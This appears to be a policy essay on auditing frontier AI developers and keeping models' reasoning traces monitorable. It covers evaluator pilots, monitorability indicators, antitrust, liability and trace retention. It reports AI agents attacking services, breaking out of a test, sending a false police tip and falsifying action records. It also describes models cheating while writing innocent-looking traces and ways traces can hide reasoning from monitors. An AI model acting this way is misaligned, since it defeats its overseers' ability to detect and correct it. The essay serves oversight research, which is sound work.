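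METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He may be right, but the same redactions protect both the company's lead and the public's safety, so an outsider can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction.

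### OpenAI's narrower pilots

On November 16, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's pilot is the most relevant to reasoning traces. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. One of their four questions is whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

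Apollo will get results from reinforcement learning, along with the available reasoning traces and rewards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can also query versions of models saved partway through training. This gives Apollo the traces and training records that an auditor needs, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unfavourable.

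The rule on conversations with employees is more restrictive. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored an alarming trace. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over whether evidence about its own conduct is published, and that evidence may exist only in people's memories.

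METR's assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can set its own priorities and largely controls which of the run's transcripts and monitoring records it samples. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and the two intend to follow this with a broader assessment in early 2027. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It will publish some findings, but Zvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair.

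Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not already approved.

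Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI gets the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Zvi notes that none of the pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, a gap that matters more for governance. Breaking those commitments can lead to a penalty under the state laws, so a regulator would probably most want an auditor to check whether OpenAI keeps them.

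Employees may also hesitate to speak frankly. Zvi reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees could take them as a warning. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said that shortly before he left, he saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already publicly promised them much more.

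Several people from the evaluating organisations had signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity, including Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff. Two months later, their organisations accepted less from OpenAI than the letter called for. They may well have judged that a narrow assessment was better than none, and nobody could have forced OpenAI to offer more. But the result shows that even a respected evaluator has little bargaining power if the developer can refuse it access.

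### Government testing and California's bills

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body funded by taxpayers, so it doesn't depend on developers for money. It decides what to test, but it needs a developer's agreement to get inside access. Despite needing this access, it has published results that were unflattering to both Anthropic and OpenAI, including the simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra.

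*UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* mentions two practical problems. To have enough time before a release, the institute considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model similar to the final one. But the proxy's reasoning traces could be more informative than the final model's. The institute also wanted evaluators to be able to protect the integrity of their tests, for example by having the developer not log them. Otherwise, a developer could learn the questions and train a model to pass.

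California legislators proposed two ways to organise private auditors. One of them, AB 1405, provided in its 2025 text for a public register where AI auditors would enrol and people could report auditors' misconduct. A register could help keep dishonest auditors out of the market. But developers would still choose and pay the auditors, and enrolment alone doesn't entitle anyone to read a trace or publish its contents.

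SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would give certified developers some protection if they were sued for harm. Rules drafted by the certifiers and approved by the state would largely determine what the certifiers saw and disclosed. The legal protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certification. But if the state approved several certifiers, a developer could pick the most lenient, as bond issuers did with rating agencies. An undemanding audit might then make it harder for an injured customer to win in court.

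*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes grading audits by how much assurance they provide, from a time-limited examination of one system up to continuous checking that could withstand deliberate deception by the developer. It calls for deep access and independent auditors, and discusses alternatives to having the audited company pay. Grades would make it harder for a company to present a six-week pilot as equal to months of unrestricted access. But they wouldn't determine who chooses the auditor, and a company that pays for the audit might press for a generous grade.

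### Leaks, scarce experts and routine audits

Developers worry that auditors will leak valuable information, and attackers do target auditors. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure workspace at the company, which reduces this risk. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that evaluators have secrets too. An auditor who runs a secret test on the developer's computers may reveal the test to the developer, so the workspace also needs to be secure against the developer.

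Scarce expertise is harder to deal with. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. Six METR employees can't provide that for Anthropic. METR recently raised commitments of about $71 million, so money isn't its only constraint, and it is now working with Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time. But auditing traces requires people who can search transcripts, check an AI monitor's mistakes and recognise suspicious training records, and those skills are probably easier to teach than building a frontier model. Scarcity may also protect the few auditors there are, because a developer that dismissed METR after a bad report would struggle to find an equally credible replacement.

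Working alongside a developer's staff can also make auditors less independent. Chiodo expects evaluators who have desks in the office and go to staff drinks to become reluctant to criticise people they like, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture." Yet Chiodo also wants auditors to have more access to staff, and it is hard to spend much time with people without befriending some of them. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A second team that reads the same traces without meeting the staff would be a better check on the first team's judgment, but it would require more experts, who are already scarce.

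Audits could also become routine, with the auditor asking the same questions every year and the developer preparing the same answers. A stronger complaint, made in the LessWrong discussion *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, is that evaluators in effect help AI companies with public relations. This has some basis, since OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists fostering trust as one of the company's aims in inviting outsiders. The reply in the same discussion is that evaluators make effective laws easier to pass, because legislators then only have to make an existing practice compulsory. The reply is plausible, since Illinois has already done something like this, but legislators could just as easily make a weak practice compulsory.

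A better way to keep audits from becoming routine is to have auditors attack the monitoring system and see what gets past it. METR spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic, in a project it reported in March 2026, and three weeks at OpenAI with a Redwood researcher, in a project it reported in October. It found new weaknesses both times. A developer can't easily prepare for an attack it hasn't thought of, and auditors who find nothing have to explain what they tried. But both companies took part voluntarily, and neither has to let METR try again.

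## Which proposals would change the incentives?

METR could attack the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI only because both companies agreed, and either can refuse next time. The main proposals would protect scrutiny by making it more expensive to refuse or more profitable to carry out. They range from publishing a few test scores to signing a treaty, and the right choice depends largely on how much a company would gain by giving up readable reasoning.

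### A small tax and a large one

Delaney and colleagues compare what a developer loses overall by keeping its models monitorable with what society gains. They consider voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year running its models, and a design with unreadable reasoning would do the same work for 3% less. Switching would save $30 million a year. The company's reputation or one large government contract might be worth more than that. Competitors might also keep a promise to one another to avoid such designs, because none of them would gain much by breaking it.

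If the unreadable design needed only a tenth of the computing, switching to it would save $900 million a year, and few companies would give that up for good publicity. Any that did might lose customers to rivals that switched. A national law with heavy penalties could stop domestic developers from switching, but foreign developers could then offer better models at lower prices. The government would probably need an agreement with other countries as well.

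It might also be wrong to insist on readable reasoning at that price. If readable reasoning prevents an average of $200 million in harm a year, it is worth $30 million but not $900 million. However, this answer depends heavily on rare disasters. If readable reasoning reduces the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, that alone is worth $1 billion a year. A rule against a very profitable design could also collapse after a few years, and developers might then all switch at once, before anyone had learned to monitor the new models.

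Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, so Delaney and colleagues recommend steps that make sense in either. Developers would publish monitorability results in system cards, governments would prepare ways to verify compliance with any later policy, and outside researchers would work on monitoring new architectures in case the present ones don't last. In his FAR.AI talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak says he thinks most policies in this area involve complex trade-offs, but he sees no significant downside to measuring monitorability and using the results in decisions about training and release.

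### Published indicators

Davies and Bearman give the most detailed plan for publishing such measurements. The July 2026 version, written for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposed four indicators and asked developers to give outsiders access to traces. The November version added a fifth indicator, which covers that access and details of the model's architecture. The last column of the table gives the November version's ratings of what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October.

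| Indicator | What the developer would disclose | Disclosure by the three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw traces and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders only | Partial at all three |
| Naturalness | An average score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the traces | Partial at all three |
| Faithfulness | Scores on several tests, from before and after the later stages of training | Partial at all three |
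| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor | Partial at all three |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor performs when it can read the trace | Full at all three |

Testers need several tests of faithfulness because traces can mislead in different ways. A model may settle on an answer and then invent a justification, which testers can expose by planting hints. It may need to write something while its real reasoning happens elsewhere, so testers alter the trace and check whether the answer gets worse. Or it may encode information in the trace's exact wording. Testers check for this by paraphrasing the trace, which should hurt performance only if the wording mattered.

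Davies and Bearman consider the full set feasible because at least one developer has reported each indicator. That is true only if partial reports count, since for four of the five indicators no company has made a full disclosure. Even the uplift results are hard to compare because they come from different tasks and methods. Still, the companies have published some unwelcome results. Google DeepMind, for example, described its Gemini 4 Argon model as "more challenging" to monitor than earlier ones, although its reasoning remained legible.

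The plan specifies what to report but not which test to use, partly so that developers can't train for a particular test. But a developer that runs five detection tests could publish only the two it did best on. Letting an outside evaluator choose some of the tests would reduce this problem.

Davies and Bearman chose their indicators by scoring 21 candidates on usefulness and practicality. They call training pressure on traces the most empirically documented cause of obfuscation, but they left it out after giving it the lowest possible mark for outside verification. A company could therefore report a decline without revealing that its own training had caused it.

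The indicators also do not measure whether a company runs its monitor on all relevant activity. In July 2026, OpenAI could have reported excellent results on all five while nobody was monitoring the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A sixth indicator, the share of the company's internal model use that a monitor reads, would be easy to understand and would address this failure.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would make changes in model design easier to notice. Companies would report "opaque serial depth," the longest chain of computation a model can perform without writing a readable step. For the hypothetical 100-layer model described earlier, the depth is about 100, and running the layers twice makes it about 200. A company could report its figure as a multiple of an openly available model's depth, which would reveal little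 about its own design.

Redwood suggests that an outside verifier could check these figures without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims to it directly. The reports would cover internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. If this system had existed in September, an outside body could have checked OpenAI's assurance that the depth of its latest models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

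But depth measures only how much room a model has for unwritten reasoning, and better models can do more with the same depth. A company could keep depth constant while its models became harder to monitor. Redwood therefore also proposes comparing models' ability without written reasoning to their overall ability, and testing how well they evade monitors when encouraged or trained to do so.

### Agreements between competitors

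The Frontier Model Forum's voluntary brief is the closest thing so far to an agreement between companies, but it lets each company decide how much monitorability to give up. Under a firmer agreement, developers would promise not to use designs above a certain opaque depth unless they could show that monitoring still worked. Each would then have less reason to fear that a rival was about to gain an advantage. Outside verification would matter a great deal, because in the game described earlier, the threat of retaliation is much weaker if rivals are slow to notice that a developer has switched to a less monitorable design.

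Competition law makes a firm agreement between AI companies risky. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If rivals jointly promise not to use a cheaper technology, customers may pay more and wait longer for better products. The companies would reply that unrestricted competition makes AI less safe. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because low bids might lead to dangerous buildings.

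Even an agreement with a clear public benefit can attract an antitrust investigation. In 2019, the US Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the federal government wanted. It dropped the case a few months later, but the investigation would still make a cautious lawyer wary of similar agreements. A company that never wanted to make such an agreement can also use competition law as an excuse.

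Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by limiting their agreement to how they measure monitorability, then publishing the results and making separate decisions about their models. They can also ask the Justice Department to review a planned agreement in advance. Congress could go further and exempt narrow safety agreements that don't cover prices, customers or release dates. A legal requirement would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be complying with the law rather than making an agreement with each other.

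### Government purchasing

A government can set conditions for the models it buys without regulating everyone else. It could require a minimum detection rate, storage of raw traces, and access for its own auditors. In the small-tax example, a contract worth $50 million a year in profit would outweigh the $30 million saving from an unreadable design. In the large-tax example, it would make almost no difference.

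Existing US law would give these conditions some force. The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a developer that certified its monitoring without checking it couldn't count on ignorance as a defense. An employee who sues on the government's behalf can usually receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

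A developer could satisfy the contract with a government version and keep selling a model with unreadable reasoning to everyone else. Conditions that also cover the company's internal use would be harder to avoid, but officials who urgently wanted the most capable model might waive them. They would be most likely to do so when the monitorability tax is large, because the less monitorable model would then have the biggest advantage.

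### A safety case before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI went further, calling for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do and saying it would support state legislation until Congress acted (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Its proposals that month included requiring a safety case before frontier training continues.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. Requiring them for training as well as deployment would cover models that developers never meant to release, such as the internal OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

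A safety-case rule would change the incentives because a developer couldn't continue its work without evidence of safety. Under the state laws, a company that knows little about its models has little to report. The rule would be quite strict, however, because training can produce the behaviour the developer needs to study, so a regulator would probably have to approve training in stages, with a new review whenever the model became much more capable.

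*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) explains what a safety case based on traces would need to show. A monitor must be able to tell from the trace what the model was using its written reasoning for, which could fail if the model reasoned without writing or wrote in a code. The trace would not have to be completely faithful, and unwritten reasoning would be acceptable for harmless tasks, but the developer would have to argue that anything seriously dangerous requires reasoning that a monitor can read. The developer may be able to argue this for a long, complicated attack, but the work of Bürger and colleagues makes the argument much harder for misconduct that depends on one short, unwritten step.

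A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI developer with a training run waiting would be under similar pressure to argue for the conclusion it wanted. A regulator should therefore ask somebody else to write the best case against continuing, and give that person access to the same traces.

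### Readable text or proven detection?

A law could instead require models to keep their reasoning readable. The main objection is that developers might then produce traces that read well but reveal little. This objection is strong, because the model that Baker and colleagues trained against a monitor kept cheating while writing acceptable traces. The LessWrong post *A concrete roadmap towards safety cases*, which discusses the safety-case paper of the same name, says that some proposed measures of monitorability can't detect coded reasoning. A model can also score badly on these measures, for example by giving nonsensical reasons for harmless answers, even if it couldn't plan a catastrophe without revealing it.

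Information theory helps explain why a trace can become more informative in general without becoming more useful to a monitor. Let X be the task, Z the trace, O the output and Y a property of the output, such as whether it contains a made-up bank charge. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) uses the relation

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

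The left side is how much information the trace gives about the output once we know the task. I(Y; Z | X) is the part that concerns the bank charge, and the remaining term covers everything else. Suppose the trace gives 3 bits about the output, but only 0.1 bit about the charge. Training could raise the total to 5 bits by making the trace describe the layout of the accounts in detail, without adding any information about the charge. The paper acknowledges that increasing the total doesn't guarantee that any particular property becomes easier to monitor. It argues that if training only adds information, no property becomes harder to monitor and at least one becomes easier.

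The same work is also a reason not to ban all training on traces, because that would rule out training meant to keep them monitorable. A ban could also miss other causes of declining monitorability, so a developer could avoid deliberately penalising traces and still lose much of their value. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* lists several such causes, including traces that accidentally reach the grader, latent reasoning, and rewards for the final answer that change how the same model writes its trace. It adds badly designed rewards to the list.

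A rule could instead require developers to show that they can detect misconduct by any method, including reading traces, watching actions or examining the model's internal activity. Evaluators could test this by planting known cases. If a developer caught all 300 planted cases, evaluators could be about 95% confident that it missed fewer than 1% of such cases, because a monitor that missed 1% would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of catching them all. The rule would also have to limit false alarms, since otherwise a monitor that flags everything would pass.

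A detection rule leaves developers free to invent better methods and would not exclude a design like DiffusionGemma for working differently. But the 1% applies only to misconduct like the planted cases. Readable traces let investigators find things they weren't looking for, as METR did when it found that agents had falsified records of their actions. A company that passed the detection test with unreadable reasoning might have no good way to discover new kinds of misconduct, even if it caught every known kind.

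I think the best rule would therefore keep readable reasoning as the default, without specifying its style, and let a developer depart from it only after showing that overseers could detect and investigate misconduct at least as well by other means. Davies and Bearman describe a similar proposal by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, published by the DeepMind Institute, which would require developers to show that a move away from written reasoning does not reduce monitorability. This puts the burden of proof on the company that expects to profit from the change. Few companies would seek an exception if readable reasoning put them at only a small disadvantage. A large disadvantage would give them a strong reason to fund research into other kinds of monitoring, but also to press for easy tests.

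### Liability for what nobody can read

Regulators can't inspect everything, so courts may bear much of the burden after something goes wrong. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that can't be monitored undermines accountability, and that progress in capabilities "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability." They cite the Hugging Face attack and other incidents from 2026: OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, Google's Gemini broke out of a test and hacked several companies, and Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

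As with the shop owner's invented bank charges, the model may have made a mistake or knowingly fabricated the tip, perhaps after doing similar things in training that the developer ignored. Without a readable trace, an injured person might be unable to prove that the developer did anything wrong.

Switching to an unreadable design could therefore save a company legal costs as well as computing costs. Courts could remove the legal saving by presuming that a developer was at fault if it chose a design that left no useful record, unless it could prove otherwise. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, similarly lets a court presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered. But the directive mainly covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so it wouldn't help the shop owner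 recover her tax fine.

Whether liability encourages a company to read traces depends on how courts treat ignorance. Suppose a developer has a 2% yearly chance of causing a $2 billion accident, and spending $11 million a year on monitoring would cut that chance to 1%. Monitoring is worthwhile for society because it prevents $20 million a year in expected harm. The table shows what the developer would expect to pay under four invented rules. The percentages are the chances that a court would make the developer pay after an accident.

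| Rule | If it didn't monitor | If it monitored | Expected yearly cost without monitoring | Expected yearly cost with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies pay mainly for dangers they knew about | 25% | 75% | $10 million | $26 million |
| The same, with complete protection for companies that monitor | 25% | 0% | $10 million | $11 million |
| Failing to monitor counts as negligence | 75% | 75% | $30 million | $26 million |
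| The company pays for any accident, whatever it knew | 100% | 100% | $40 million | $31 million |

Under the knowledge-based rule, a developer's expected costs more than double if it monitors reasoning traces, because its files may then contain a warning it failed to act on. Complete protection from lawsuits doesn't quite remove the incentive to avoid monitoring, since not monitoring is still $1 million cheaper. Treating a failure to monitor as negligence does remove it, and so does making the developer pay for every accident. These results depend on the chosen numbers, but they suggest that rewarding developers for monitoring may not work unless failing to monitor also becomes expensive. None of the rules would work properly if the damage exceeded what the developer could pay.

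A safe harbour, which protects companies that meet certain conditions, can be useful if it is narrow, and US aviation has a good model. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a programme run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An equivalent for AI could stop regulators from fining a developer for a problem it found in its models' reasoning traces, reported quickly and repaired, while leaving victims free to sue. A broader safe harbour would let a company get legal protection by installing a cheap monitor and then ignoring the alerts.

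Requiring companies to retain traces would reduce their incentive to leave them unread. A company that never reads its traces would still have to keep them, and an injured person's lawyer could read them later. US courts can already punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but routine deletion before that point is usually legal. A fixed retention period would close much of this gap, and inspectors could check compliance by requesting traces from randomly chosen days.

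Storage would cost very little. At about four bytes per token, the company with 10 billion tokens a day would produce 40 gigabytes a day, or 14.6 terabytes a year. At $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing a full year's traces would cost about $300 a month. Privacy is a more serious objection, since the traces may contain medical or financial details. The law could restrict access and limit how long traces are kept, with a longer period after an incident. A duty to retain traces also gives developers a new reason to train models to write innocent-looking ones, so it should cover training records.

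Whistleblower protection helps when the records are misleading or nobody outside knows which ones to request. An employee may know that the company penalised certain kinds of reasoning, which Davies and Bearman consider almost impossible to verify from outside. But protection against dismissal may not be enough for an employee with very valuable shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. At those rates, the reward from a $1 million fine under California's AI law would be at most $300,000, and some frontier researchers could easily lose that much in shares by reporting their employer.

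Of the three, I would start with retention. It is cheap, easy to check and useful even if nobody at the company wants to look, while a safe harbour and whistleblower protection both depend on somebody noticing a problem.

### Agreements between countries

National rules become harder to sustain as the tax grows, because developers may move abroad or lose to foreign competitors. Governments could agree on common limits on unreadable designs, or on a common standard of proof for exceptions. Ansari notes that countries could set up shared certification bodies and recognise one another's results. Certified developers could then sell in every participating country, while uncertified ones would lose access to a large market.

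Checking compliance would be difficult. Ansari finds that none of his 20 methods for governing deployed AI is adequate against a highly capable state that wants to cheat. Governments would also hesitate to let foreign inspectors read traces that might contain military secrets or valuable research. A figure such as opaque serial depth would be easier to share than the traces or a model's full design, but someone both sides trust would still have to verify it.

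Openly available models are the easiest to check, because anyone can examine their architecture and run tests. For publicly sold closed models, a foreign government could at least measure how well they solve problems without written steps, and a sudden improvement would be a reason to ask questions. It couldn't test a model that a company or an army used only internally, and a country that wanted to break the agreement would have good reason to keep its most capable model internal.
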